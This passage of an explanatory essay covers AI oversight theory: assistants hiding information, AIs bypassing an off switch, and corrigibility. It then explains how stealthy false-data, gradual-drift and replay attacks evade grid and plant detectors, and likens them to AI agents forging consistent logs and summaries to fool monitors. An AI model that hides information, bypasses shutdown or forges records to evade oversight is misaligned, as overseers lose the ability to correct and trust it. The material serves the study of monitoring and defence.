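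If the assistant knows nothing that the human does not, at least one optimal pair of policies for the two involves no interference with what the human observes. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when it will work, and they average half a point. An assistant that shares her goals therefore turns logging on, even though the log will show when its installation failed.

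An assistant can have a reason to hide information from the human it is helping when it has private information and no other way to pass it on. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. The assistant can remove entries from the list but cannot send her a message. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whatever she picks will work. She loses information about which versions are available, and every optimal pair of human and assistant policies in this game requires that loss.

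Somebody who knows only that entries are missing has less information than the full list would give. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn something from the shorter list that she could not learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair always avoids interference when the assistant's whole policy is taken into account, as in the second case. They also prove that the assistant never needs an interfering action if it can send unlimited free messages that the human understands. They doubt that this settles the matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people and AI systems can misunderstand each other.

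The assistant may also interfere with what a user sees to learn what she wants. In one example, a user picks between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look like it has graphics processors, watches which she picks, and uses what it learns when it later has to choose for her. This goes beyond withholding information, because the display is false. The result assumes that she picks the option she likes best and doesn't use her choice to send a signal. The assistant no longer needs to interfere if it and the user can both communicate freely.

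The third reason is human error, which applies even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model, called Boltzmann rationality, in which people often choose wrongly between options of similar value but rarely when one is far better. For example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 points, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual lists the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting. At one level of rationality, a user with the manual picks correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average of 3.86 points. Withholding the manual and giving her only the summary raises her average slightly, to 3.93, because she then expects a difference of 4 and picks correctly 98% of the time.

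To see how these pressures trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can hide products before the human chooses. The simulation ran 30,000 trials in each setting.

When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid reduced the average reward. The more it knew, the more hiding products helped. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. Hiding too many products from a human who chose well wasted what she knew. There were no human participants, so the figures describe the model's behaviour rather than people's.

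An overseer who finds that an agent has filtered a log or hidden an option therefore can't infer bad aims from that alone. A better test is whether the agent could have explained what it was doing. Most language-model agents can write to their users, so an agent that removes incompatible versions can add a sentence saying so. Silence is harder to excuse when a message would have taken almost no effort, though it still doesn't prove that the agent's goals conflict with the user's. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

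### Better information and the off switch

Giving the human better information can make an AI system defer to her less, even though it seems an obvious remedy. In the original off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an AI that is unsure what a human wants, and shares her payoff, has good reason to let her switch it off, because it can learn from her decision whether its plan was good. But the human in that game knows everything the AI knows.

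*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human and the AI each see part of the situation. The AI can bypass the off switch by acting at once, shut itself down, or wait for the human to approve the action or switch the AI off.

In the paper's first example, an AI has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is old or modern. All combinations are equally likely. Running old code gains 3 points on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, while running modern code loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0. If the AI always waits for the human's approval, she should give it only on version 2.0, and they average 1 point. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only with modern code, they average 1.75.

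A second example shows how better information backfires. The operating system now has three equally likely versions, and the code is type A or type B. The table gives the payoff from running the code.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI to wait for her approval every time. She approves on version 2.0 and they average 1 point. If she can see the full version number and the AI still always waits, the average rises to 7/6. But the AI can do better by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B. She then knows that any request concerns type B, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves otherwise, which raises the average to 4/3. She has learned more and their payoff has risen, but the AI now acts without asking her half the time.

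When the AI waits for approval, its request tells the human which type of code it has. The human's extra information makes that message more valuable, but the AI can send it only if it doesn't wait when it has the other type. Garber and colleagues show that other sensible measures can also make the AI wait less: giving it less information and letting it send a few more messages.

If the human knows everything the AI knows, or the AI can tell the human all of it, there is an optimal plan in which the AI always waits. If the human's knowledge or the AI's ability to share information improves but remains incomplete, such a plan is not guaranteed.

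Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides from her own observations and infers nothing from the AI's decision to wait. Giving her more information can still make the AI wait less. In some games it can also lower the shared payoff, which gives the AI a reason to keep her less informed.

### Limits of the models

Many of these results show only that a game with a certain property exists, not how often a real assistant would face such a choice. Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples arise naturally. Their model also has a single round, and the human loses no payoff by giving feedback.

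Optimal play is also a strong assumption, because finding an optimal pair of policies in a partially observable assistance game is extremely hard in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. Its efficient learning methods approach about 63% of the best achievable value, and it proves that no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction. Real assistants may therefore settle on policies that theorems about optimal play do not describe, and may interfere more or less than those theorems predict.

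The shared payoff is also an idealization. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. An AI that bypasses the off switch to raise the payoff could then cause harm, even though its policy is optimal under that function.

Lang and colleagues' rater is unrealistic in a different way, since nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events behind a log. Lang and Forré replace those probabilities with beliefs about a few features, such as whether the hand gripped the ball. They also show that software may not need an exact model of these beliefs if its model is flexible enough to represent them. So far, this work has not been tested in experiments.

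Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that report on their own work, an omission that matters more for oversight. In their model, what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment. An agent that writes its own closing summary has more control over what the rater sees, so the model probably understates the problem.

Two papers respond to the off-switch results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the original argument weakens if the human is irrational, the AI is overconfident, or the AI can get the same information elsewhere. In the last case, the AI might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models oversight without relying on the AI's uncertainty about human preferences.

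In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the AI several separate goals in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one. He proves that this keeps the AI open to correction and shutdown in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Developers would still have to train a real system to follow that order. If the training scores depend on what an evaluator can observe, the system could score well by merely appearing to follow it.

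## Bad-data detectors and the false readings they cannot see

Overseers who cannot be sure of a system's aims can still check whether its data are consistent. Power grid operators do this with a bad-data detector, which flags measurements that disagree with each other or with a model of the grid. The detector works well against broken meters but misses false readings that somebody has chosen to agree with each other. Some brief algebra shows exactly which readings those are.

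### From meter readings to an estimate

State estimation combines a control room's many slightly inaccurate readings into one best guess of what the grid is doing.

Take two power lines that merge into a third, with a meter on each. The first line carries x₁ megawatts, the second carries x₂, and the third carries x₁ + x₂. In a linear model, the equation for a grid's meter readings, z = h(x) + e, becomes

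z = Hx + e

In this example, the state x is the pair x₁ and x₂, and H is a table of numbers with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown. Its rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) because the first meter measures x₁, the second measures x₂, and the third measures their sum.

Suppose the true flows are 10 and 5, and each meter has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5. The readings might then be 10.2, 4.9 and 15.4. These don't quite agree, because the first two add up to 15.1, not 15.4.

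The usual method, weighted least squares, looks for the state that fits all the readings best. For each meter it takes the gap between the actual reading and the reading a candidate state would produce, squares it, and divides by the square of that meter's typical error, so that accurate meters count for more. The estimate x̂ is the state with the smallest total. If W is a table with 1/σ² for each meter on its diagonal, where σ is the meter's typical error, the solution is

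x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

In the example, x̂ is 10.3 and 5.0, which implies 15.3 on the third line. The residual is the difference between the readings received and those the estimated state would produce, here −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. The test statistic J is the weighted sum of the squared residuals, which is 3 × 0.1² / 0.5² = 0.12.

The alarm threshold for J depends on how many more readings there are than unknowns. With m readings and n unknowns, a state can always fit n suitable readings perfectly, so only the surplus, m − n, provides a check. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The example has one degree of freedom, so an operator who sets the threshold at 3.84 accepts a false alarm on 5% of the sets of readings that contain no bad data.

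### A fault the test can detect but not locate

Now the first meter develops a fault and shows 13, while the other two correctly show 5 and 15. The best fit is 12 and 4, which implies 16 on the third line. The residuals are 1, 1 and −1, and J is 3 / 0.25 = 12, far above 3.84, so the alarm goes off.

*Modelling and Performance Evaluation of Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Anwar, Mahmood and Pickering, 2016) describes the standard routine for identifying which meter an operator should distrust. The software divides each residual by the spread expected from ordinary measurement error, removes the reading with the largest result, and estimates the state again, repeating these steps until the remaining readings pass.

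The routine cannot identify the bad reading here, because all three normalized residuals are the same size, about 3.5. Removing any one reading leaves two readings for two unknowns, which fit perfectly, so the data support all three explanations equally well. The flows are 10 and 5 without the first meter, 13 and 2 without the second, and 13 and 5 without the third.

A second meter on the first line would identify the faulty one. If it shows 10, there are two surplus readings, the threshold rises to 5.99, and J is 21.6. The normalized residuals are about 4.6 for the faulty meter, 3.1 for the other meter on that line, and 1.9 for each of the remaining two. The software removes the faulty reading, and the other three are consistent with values of 10 and 5.

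### False readings that agree

Suppose instead that somebody controls the first and third of the original three meters and changes the readings to 13, 5 and 18. Since 13 + 5 = 18, the estimate is 13 and 5, every residual is zero, and no alarm sounds. The operator believes the first line carries 3 megawatts more than it does.

This is a stealthy false data injection, a set of false measurements chosen to agree with each other so that the residual does not grow. In 2009, Liu and colleagues proved that such attacks exist for every grid under the linear model. Let c be any list of errors that the attacker wants to put into the estimated state, and let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

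(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by exactly c, but the residual is unchanged. In the example, c is (3, 0), so Hc is (3, 0, 3). The table adds Hc to the honest readings from before.

| Readings | Estimated flows | Residuals | J | Alarm above 3.84? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 10.2, 4.9, 15.4 | 10.3 and 5.0 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | No |
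| Faulty: 13, 5, 15 | 12 and 4 | 1, 1, −1 | 12 | Yes |
| False but consistent: 13, 5, 18 | 13 and 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| Honest plus Hc: 13.2, 4.9, 18.4 | 13.3 and 5.0 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | No |

A better threshold formula or closer inspection of individual residuals would not help, because every residual is the same as before. The false readings equal H(x + c) + e, which is what untampered meters would send if the grid were in state x + c. To tell the two cases apart, an operator needs outside information, such as a reading the attacker couldn't change or some knowledge of which states are plausible.

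Engineers already had methods for finding bad readings that are related to each other. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods differ in how they identify the bad readings, but all of them start searching only if the residual is too large, so an attacker who keeps it small can avoid detection.

### How many meters it takes

An attacker can rarely change every reading. An attacker who can reach only k of the m meters must leave the other m − k alone, so the entries of Hc for those meters must be zero. That gives m − k equations for the n entries of c. If k is greater than m − n, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. The untouched meters are then too few to determine the state by themselves.

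With three meters and two unknowns, any two meters are enough to determine both unknowns. An attacker who controls the first and second meters can add 3 to one reading and subtract 3 from the other, and the unaltered reading of 15 on the third line will still be consistent with them.

Controlling more than m − n meters guarantees that an attack exists, but far fewer can be enough. Liu and colleagues ran simulations on standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses (a bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect). The largest grid has 1,122 meters and 300 unknowns, so the guarantee requires controlling 823 meters. Yet in every grid they tested, four well-chosen meters were enough to produce some false estimate, and a regular PC found them in about a tenth of a second or less. Most entries of H are zero, because a meter responds only to its own part of the grid. In the 300-bus grid,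 one of the unknowns affects just four meters, so changing those four consistently is enough to falsify it.

| Attacker's aim on the 300-bus grid | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Any false estimate, using meters picked at random | About 30% of them for a 60% chance, 40% for near certainty |
| Any false estimate, using meters the attacker picks | 4 |
| A chosen error in one unknown, with no effect on the others | About 10 in most cases, always under 40 |
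| A chosen error in one unknown, whatever happens to the others | 27 at most |
| Chosen errors in ten unknowns, with no effect on the others | 55 to 140 |

The gap between the first two rows also matters for defence. A defender has to choose which meters to protect, because even a small set of compromised meters is dangerous in the wrong place, whereas a random set is usually harmless until it is large.

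An attacker who controls too few meters for a perfect attack can still exploit the tolerance that the test allows for ordinary measurement errors. In the three-meter example, an attacker who controls only the first meter could raise its reading from 10 to 11.6. If the other two meters read exactly 5 and 15, J is 3.4 and the readings pass, while the estimate of x₁ rises to about 11.1. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of attack can do more damage in larger grids.

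### When the alarm points at the honest meter

False readings can also cause the software to discard a correct reading from a working meter. In the version with a second meter on the first line, suppose an attacker raises the first and third readings by 3 but leaves the added meter alone. The readings are then 13, 5, 18 and 10. They clearly disagree, and J is again 21.6, but the correct reading of 10 has the largest normalized residual. The software removes it and accepts the other three, because 13, 5 and 18 agree perfectly.

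Anwar and colleagues mention earlier research on attacks designed to make a control room blame correctly functioning meters. An extra uncompromised meter therefore helps only if the response to the alarm is sensible. Deleting whichever reading disagrees most is sensible when faults are independent and rare, because several meters are unlikely to fail in a coordinated way. But an attacker may control most of the relevant readings, in which case the reading that disagrees most may be the correct one. Sending someone to look at the line would have exposed the attack.

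### What an attacker has to know

Liu and colleagues acknowledged practical limits to such attacks and concluded in 2011 that they "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". The attacker needs H, which depends on how the grid's lines connect at that moment. Maintenance and breakdowns change these connections often, and the current layout is normally available only in well-guarded control centres. The attacker also has to alter readings from meters in protected places such as substations, or intercept the data on the way. Experienced operators might notice something odd. The proof covers only the linear model, which becomes less accurate as grids grow.

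Researchers have since weakened several of these obstacles. Apart from random errors, genuine readings always have the form Hx, so an attacker with a long enough record of them can learn which combinations can occur and construct consistent false readings without seeing H. Anwar and colleagues showed that earlier versions of this blind attack fail when the record contains large errors from broken devices, because the attacker then learns the wrong pattern. They also gave a method that filters out such errors first. The grid's layout must stay the same while the attacker is collecting readings, so frequent changes still offer some protection.

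The protection operators provide is hard to quantify. The 2003 blackout is a discouraging precedent, because FirstEnergy's staff trusted screens that showed no alarms over correct phone reports.

A wrong estimate matters because people and software act on it, including the control software that decides how much each power station should produce. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, searched for false readings that would lead this software to overload a line. They limited the size of the attack and how far the apparent demand for power could shift. Tests on a more realistic nonlinear model showed that moderate shifts were enough if the attacker picked the right part of the grid. The attacker doesn't have to touch the line, because the operator's own software issues the harmful instructions.

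Most of this evidence comes from simulated grids. Teixeira, Dán and Sandberg (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, went further by testing stealthy false data on state-of-the-art control-room software, using an example network of 14 substations and 40 branches.

### Nonlinear grids

Real power flows depend on products and sines of the unknowns, so a more accurate model replaces Hx with a nonlinear function h(x). Control rooms probably use such a model in most cases, according to *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021), and it easily exposes attacks designed for the linear model.

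A small change to the example shows why. Suppose the third meter displays the product of x₁ and x₂ instead of their sum, as electrical power is the product of voltage and current. The correct readings are 10, 5 and 50. To make x₁ look like 13, the attacker has to raise the third reading by 3 times x₂, or 15, to 65. In the linear case, the attacker could add 3 to the first and third readings without knowing x₁ or x₂. Now the attacker must also know x₂. An attacker who guessed that x₂ was 4 would add only 12 to the third reading and leave a mismatch.

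An attacker can still avoid detection if they can estimate the current state, at least in the part of the grid where the readings change. *PowerFDNet* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) credits Hug and colleagues with extending the attack to nonlinear grids in 2012. The attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) instead of Hc, which again leaves the residual unchanged. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) also concludes that a nonlinear estimator can generally reveal attacks built on the linear model but cannot reveal those built on the exact equations.

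*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains this geometrically. Each possible set of readings is a point in space. The sets that physics allows form a surface, and the residual measures how far the received readings lie from it. With the original three meters, the surface is the plane where the third reading equals the sum of the first two. In a nonlinear grid, the surface is curved. In both cases, moving the readings along the surface does not increase the residual. The paper also describes how an attacker could learn the surface from past readings and the general form of the power equations, without knowing the particular grid's details.

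This version of the argument applies to AI agents better than the matrix does, because it needs no formula for a transcript. Only some combinations of records could have come from an honest run. In the falsified entries of July 2026, the output did not match the command beside it, which is the equivalent of a large residual. But an agent that writes the test output, the log and the closing message can make all three consistent. Comparing them would still catch accidents and careless forgeries, but would miss a careful forgery.

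### Adding up small discrepancies

The detectors described so far judge each set of readings separately. Some others keep a running total of discrepancies, because a discrepancy too small to matter in one set of readings may matter a great deal if it persists.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied the best-known of these, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. A model predicts each new reading from earlier readings and, in better versions, from the commands sent to the equipment. If r is the gap between the prediction and the reading at step k, the total S starts at zero and changes by the rule

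S(k + 1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The allowance δ is a little larger than the average gap in normal operation, so the total S tends to fall back towards zero when the only errors are ordinary ones. When S passes a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

In a made-up example, normal gaps average 0.4 and δ is 0.5. A test that triggers an alarm only when a single gap exceeds 1.0 would never flag readings that are always 0.9 off. The CUSUM total would grow by 0.4 with each reading and pass a threshold of 3 at the eighth.

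If the only check is whether the three meters agree, adding up residuals cannot flag readings of 13, 5 and 18, because the residuals are all zero. Adding them up helps when the residuals come from comparing each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. If the first line carried 10 a moment ago and nothing has changed in the grid, a reading of 13 will differ from the prediction even though it agrees with the other meters.

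An attacker who knows the detector can evade it by changing the readings gradually. Against the single-gap test in the example, each false reading can be 1.0 away from the prediction. Against CUSUM, the attacker can make one larger jump that brings the total just up to the threshold, and must then keep every gap at 0.5. Each prediction builds on the false readings already received, so the gaps add up and the displayed value drifts steadily away from the truth. In this example, CUSUM halves the speed of the drift but does not stop it.

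### Measuring a detector by the harm it lets through

Detection rate is useless for comparing detectors against an attacker who always stays below the threshold, because every detector scores zero. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how far an undetected attacker can push some important quantity per unit of time. They plot this against the average time between false alarms, because almost any detector can limit attackers if it can sound the alarm constantly. They prefer that time to a false-alarm rate because a low rate can still mean frequent false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes a decision every second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

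The experiments at a room-sized water treatment plant show that a detector's usual score can be misleading. The plant doses water with acid to control its pH. A simple linear model combined with CUSUM caught all of the first attacks tried, which is a perfect result by the usual standard. One of these attacks kept the acid pump running while reporting that it was off, and a test that checked each gap between predicted and reported readings separately missed it.

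They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the test and the threshold. Against a more detailed linear model, the attacker could push the pH below 5, where the acid damages filters and pipes, in less than three minutes. Against the best nonlinear model, this took more than five. None of the models could prevent it indefinitely. The extra two minutes may help if someone is going to inspect the tank, but they matter little if nobody looks until the next morning.

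In a second experiment, a controller closed a water tank's inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres. The tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so to cause a spill the attacker had to get the reported level 0.3 metres below the real one. With a single-gap test, the attacker could do this unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. CUSUM prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes. It also did better than the single-gap test in simulations of grid frequency and on data from a large working water utility. Yet most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had used single-gap tests.

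The prediction model mattered at least as much as the running total. In the grid simulation, models that accounted for the control commands limited the attacker about ten times as well as models that used only past readings. On the utility's data, a model of two closely related signals did better than a model of one, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

All of these gains depend on how much the attacker controls. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls every sensor and every actuator (the pumps and valves that carry out commands) can report exactly what the model predicts while putting the plant into any condition. Replaying old, normal readings is one simple way to attempt this. An AI agent that carries out a task and writes all the records of it has the same kind of control.

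### Detectors trained on past readings

The readings 13, 5 and 18 agree with each other but could still be unusual. If the first line has never carried more than 11 megawatts at that time of day, a detector trained on past readings can flag the 13. Unlike the residual test, such a detector uses information about which states are plausible.

Learned detectors have a long record of good results in published studies. Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, found that many earlier statistical methods caught only attacks that made the grid look abnormal and missed those that matched the pattern of past data. Machine learning seemed likely to do better. Yin and colleagues' detector, for example, learns how readings normally vary across the grid and over time.

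Recent tests show how much these results depend on the attacker. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained detectors on the classical attack, which shifts one or two unknowns by 5%, then tested them on three newer attacks in which a neural network trained on past readings generates false readings. This is a different team from the one that proved the 2009 theorem. Most of the scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

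| Detector | Classical attack | Neural-network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.68 |
| Decision trees | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Ordinary residual test | Not tested | Catches 1% to 5% |

The ordinary residual test did no better than chance, since it also flags 4% to 5% of genuine readings. The neural network detector went from nearly perfect to useless because it had learned to recognize one kind of attack, and the new attacks look different.

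A network trained to imitate past readings learns the predictable part and averages out the random errors, so its output varies less than real readings do. In Liu, Wu and Liu's tests on the 14-bus grid, J had a median of about 40 for honest readings and between 2 and 10 for generated ones. The ordinary test passes the generated readings because it raises an alarm only when J exceeds 56.9. A simple remedy is a two-sided test, which also flags suspiciously low values. It caught 89% to 99% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

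An attacker might stop training the generator early, while its errors are still large enough to look natural. In the experiments this didn't work well, because the values of J were too spread out. Whenever the ordinary test missed nearly all the attacks, the two-sided test still caught at least 73% of them.

The two-sided test still has a large gap, because it cannot catch the original attack of 2009, which leaves J unchanged. In the three-meter example, an attacker who adds 3 to two of the honest readings keeps their natural errors, so J stays at 0.12. The test does catch attackers who invent readings from scratch, such as exactly 13, 5 and 18, because their J of zero is suspiciously low for real meters. But these attackers could add artificial errors of the right size, which does not look difficult. Liu, Wu and Liu exclude attackers who adapt to their test, so the 89% to 99% applies only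 to those who don't know about it or don't respond to it.

Ordinary changes in the grid can also make a learned detector fail. In a second paper, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026), the same three researchers added and removed power lines after training. A detector that used raw readings, this time trained on the neural-network attacks, fell from an F1 score of 0.75 to zero. One that used the full list of residuals fell from 0.98 to between 0.002 and 0.44. A detector that used only J stayed at 0.99, because J depends on the number of surplus readings rather than on how the lines connect. But when the meters' ordinary measurement errors were correlated, a version of the test that needs no examples of attacks dropped from about 0.96 to 0.64.

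The attacks in that paper raised the typical error in the estimated flow on the worst-affected line from 0.3 megawatts in normal operation to 4.9 megawatts, about 16% of the flow.

Attackers can also target the learned detector. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, start from false readings that already pass the residual test. A carefully designed extra change can hide these readings from a learned detector as well. To keep the attacker's knowledge out of date, they use a pool of detectors, which makes the boundary between normal and suspicious readings unpredictable. They also deliberately vary the electrical properties of the power lines, retraining the detector each time. This defence reached an accuracy of up to 94.2% in simulations. Varying the lines also helps against the attack described by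 the 2009 theorem, because an attacker who uses an old H will produce readings that no longer agree.

AI monitors face the same difficulty, as the fixed monitor in Li and colleagues' experiment showed. A monitor's score on known bad transcripts is like the first round of tests at the water plant, where the detector caught everything. Urbina and colleagues' question is harder to answer but more useful. Applied to a monitor, it asks how much an agent that knows how the monitor works could do undetected when false alarms are limited to a rate that reviewers can handle.

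## Replayed readings and hidden test signals

An attacker who replays old, normal readings doesn't need equations to make them agree with each other. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used Stuxnet's code and evidence about the plant's design to reconstruct how the malware worked.

The earlier of Stuxnet's two attacks targeted the system that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values. Then it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, and played the recording in a loop to the plant's own control program. That program kept running on the false inputs, but its commands no longer had any effect. The loop also supplied the control room screens and any software alarms, so both would have indicated normal operation while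 the pressure rose.

The recording and the loop are in the code, so Langner's analysis establishes what the screens would have displayed, but not what any operator saw or thought. The results at Natanz are not well established either. Langner writes that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. Because the code closely monitored the pressure, he infers that the attackers wanted to wear out the centrifuges without being detected.

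Many retellings, including *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), place the replay loop in the second attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuges. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The second attack suspended the control program, so the speeds stored in its memory stopped updating. Any screen displaying them would have shown the last normal values, much like FirstEnergy's paper charts in 2003. Since the speed hardly varies in normal operation, a frozen number would have looked right. Langner thinks staff without ear protection could still have heard the centrifuges slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120.

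### Why old readings pass

Replayed readings pass a residual test because they came from working sensors on the same plant, so they agree with each other as well as they did when first recorded. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) add in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* that when a plant runs in a steady state, replayed and live readings have exactly the same statistics. In the abstract of a *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares the attack to intruders replaying old security video during a break-in.

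Replayed readings can also fool a detector that predicts each reading from the commands sent to the plant, because those commands usually depend on the readings. If the recording shows a tank slightly low, the controller orders slightly more water, as it did when the recording was made, so the commands soon match the recorded readings.

The ordinary test can still catch some replays. When the replay starts, the recording won't quite match the software's running estimate of the plant's state. In most of the systems researchers have analyzed, this mismatch dies away. But *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that if the combined behaviour of the estimator and controller is unstable, the mismatch grows without limit and the test eventually catches the replay.

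### A secret signal in the controls

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy now called a physical watermark, a small secret random signal added to the commands. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The controller calculates its normal command, and the operator's software adds a random number to it. The random numbers average zero over time.
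2. The software remembers these numbers and uses a model of the plant to predict how they should affect the next reading.
3. When the reading arrives, the software tests whether it contains the predicted effect.

A replayed reading contains the effect of the random numbers in use when the attacker recorded it, instead of the latest numbers, which would affect a live reading.

For a single sensor, let y be the distance of the reading from its normal level and p the predicted effect of the watermark. N is the variance of the ordinary noise, and M is the variance of the watermark's effect on the reading. The test used by Liu, Mo and colleagues then becomes

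g = (y − p)² / N − y² / (N + M)

and the alarm sounds when g reaches a chosen threshold. The first term measures how badly the reading fits a live plant, and the second how badly it fits a replay.

Suppose N and M are both 1 and the watermark should have raised the reading by p = 1.5. A live reading of 1.2 gives g = 0.09 − 0.72 = −0.63. A replayed reading of −0.8 gives g = 5.29 − 0.32 = 4.97. A single reading can be misleading, because noise sometimes pushes a live reading far from p or a replayed one close to it. But g averages zero for live readings and 2M/N for replayed ones, so the evidence builds up over many readings.

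### The price of a watermark

The random signal, or watermark, disturbs the plant it protects. Engineers often measure the disturbance with the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) cost, which averages the squared deviations from the target and the squared control effort. In *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), this cost rises in proportion to the watermark's variance, and so does the minimum amount of information that a replay reveals. Without a watermark, that minimum is zero.

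Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks with two pumps and two level sensors. In their replay demonstration, the watermark raised the LQG cost by 30%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the cost came entirely from deviations in the water level, a 30% increase would mean the typical deviation grew by about 14%, because the cost is calculated from squared deviations. A larger watermark improves detection but makes control worse.

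A weaker watermark can still work if the operator has time. By a rough calculation that assumes N = 1 and independent readings, an operator who adds up g needs about 16 readings to catch 95% of replays at a 5% false-alarm rate when M is 1, about 110 when M is 0.1, and about 1,100 when M is 0.01. At one reading per second, the weakest of these watermarks would take around 18 minutes to expose a replay, but it would reduce control performance only a hundredth as much as the strongest.

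The operator can also choose where to add the noise. Liu, Mo and colleagues prove that the best watermark usually puts all of it into a single combination of inputs, the one whose effect shows up most clearly in the readings for a given loss in control performance. They also give a method for learning a model of the plant while it runs, so the operator doesn't need an exact one in advance.

### Sensors that invent their readings

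An attacker with a model of the plant can calculate new false readings instead of replaying old ones. Satchidanandan and Kumar consider a plant whose state x changes by the rule

x[t + 1] = a·x[t] + b·u[t] + w[t + 1]

where u is the command, w is a random disturbance, and a and b are known numbers. A dishonest sensor that knows the controller's rule also knows which command each of its reports will produce. It can simulate the plant with made-up disturbances and report the result without measuring anything. The controller can't object, because the made-up disturbances could have been the real ones.

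Dynamic watermarking adds a secret random number e[t] to each command. The software uses the reports to calculate the part of each change that the state and the normal command don't explain. One test subtracts the effect of the secret numbers from this unexplained part and checks that the remaining variance equals that of the disturbances. The other test leaves the effect in and checks that the variance is larger by the amount the secret numbers should add.

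The table gives an example with b = 1, disturbances with a variance of 1 and secret numbers with a variance of 0.25.

| Sensor | Secret effect subtracted (should be 1) | Secret effect left in (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1.25 |
| Simulates disturbances with variance 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Simulates disturbances with variance 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Simulates disturbances with variance 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

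The dishonest sensor can pass either test by adjusting its made-up disturbances, but it cannot pass both because it has no access to the secret numbers. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove more generally that, over an unlimited time, any sensor that passes both tests can add only distortion whose average power is zero. They extend this result to plants with many sensors, even if all of them are dishonest and work together.

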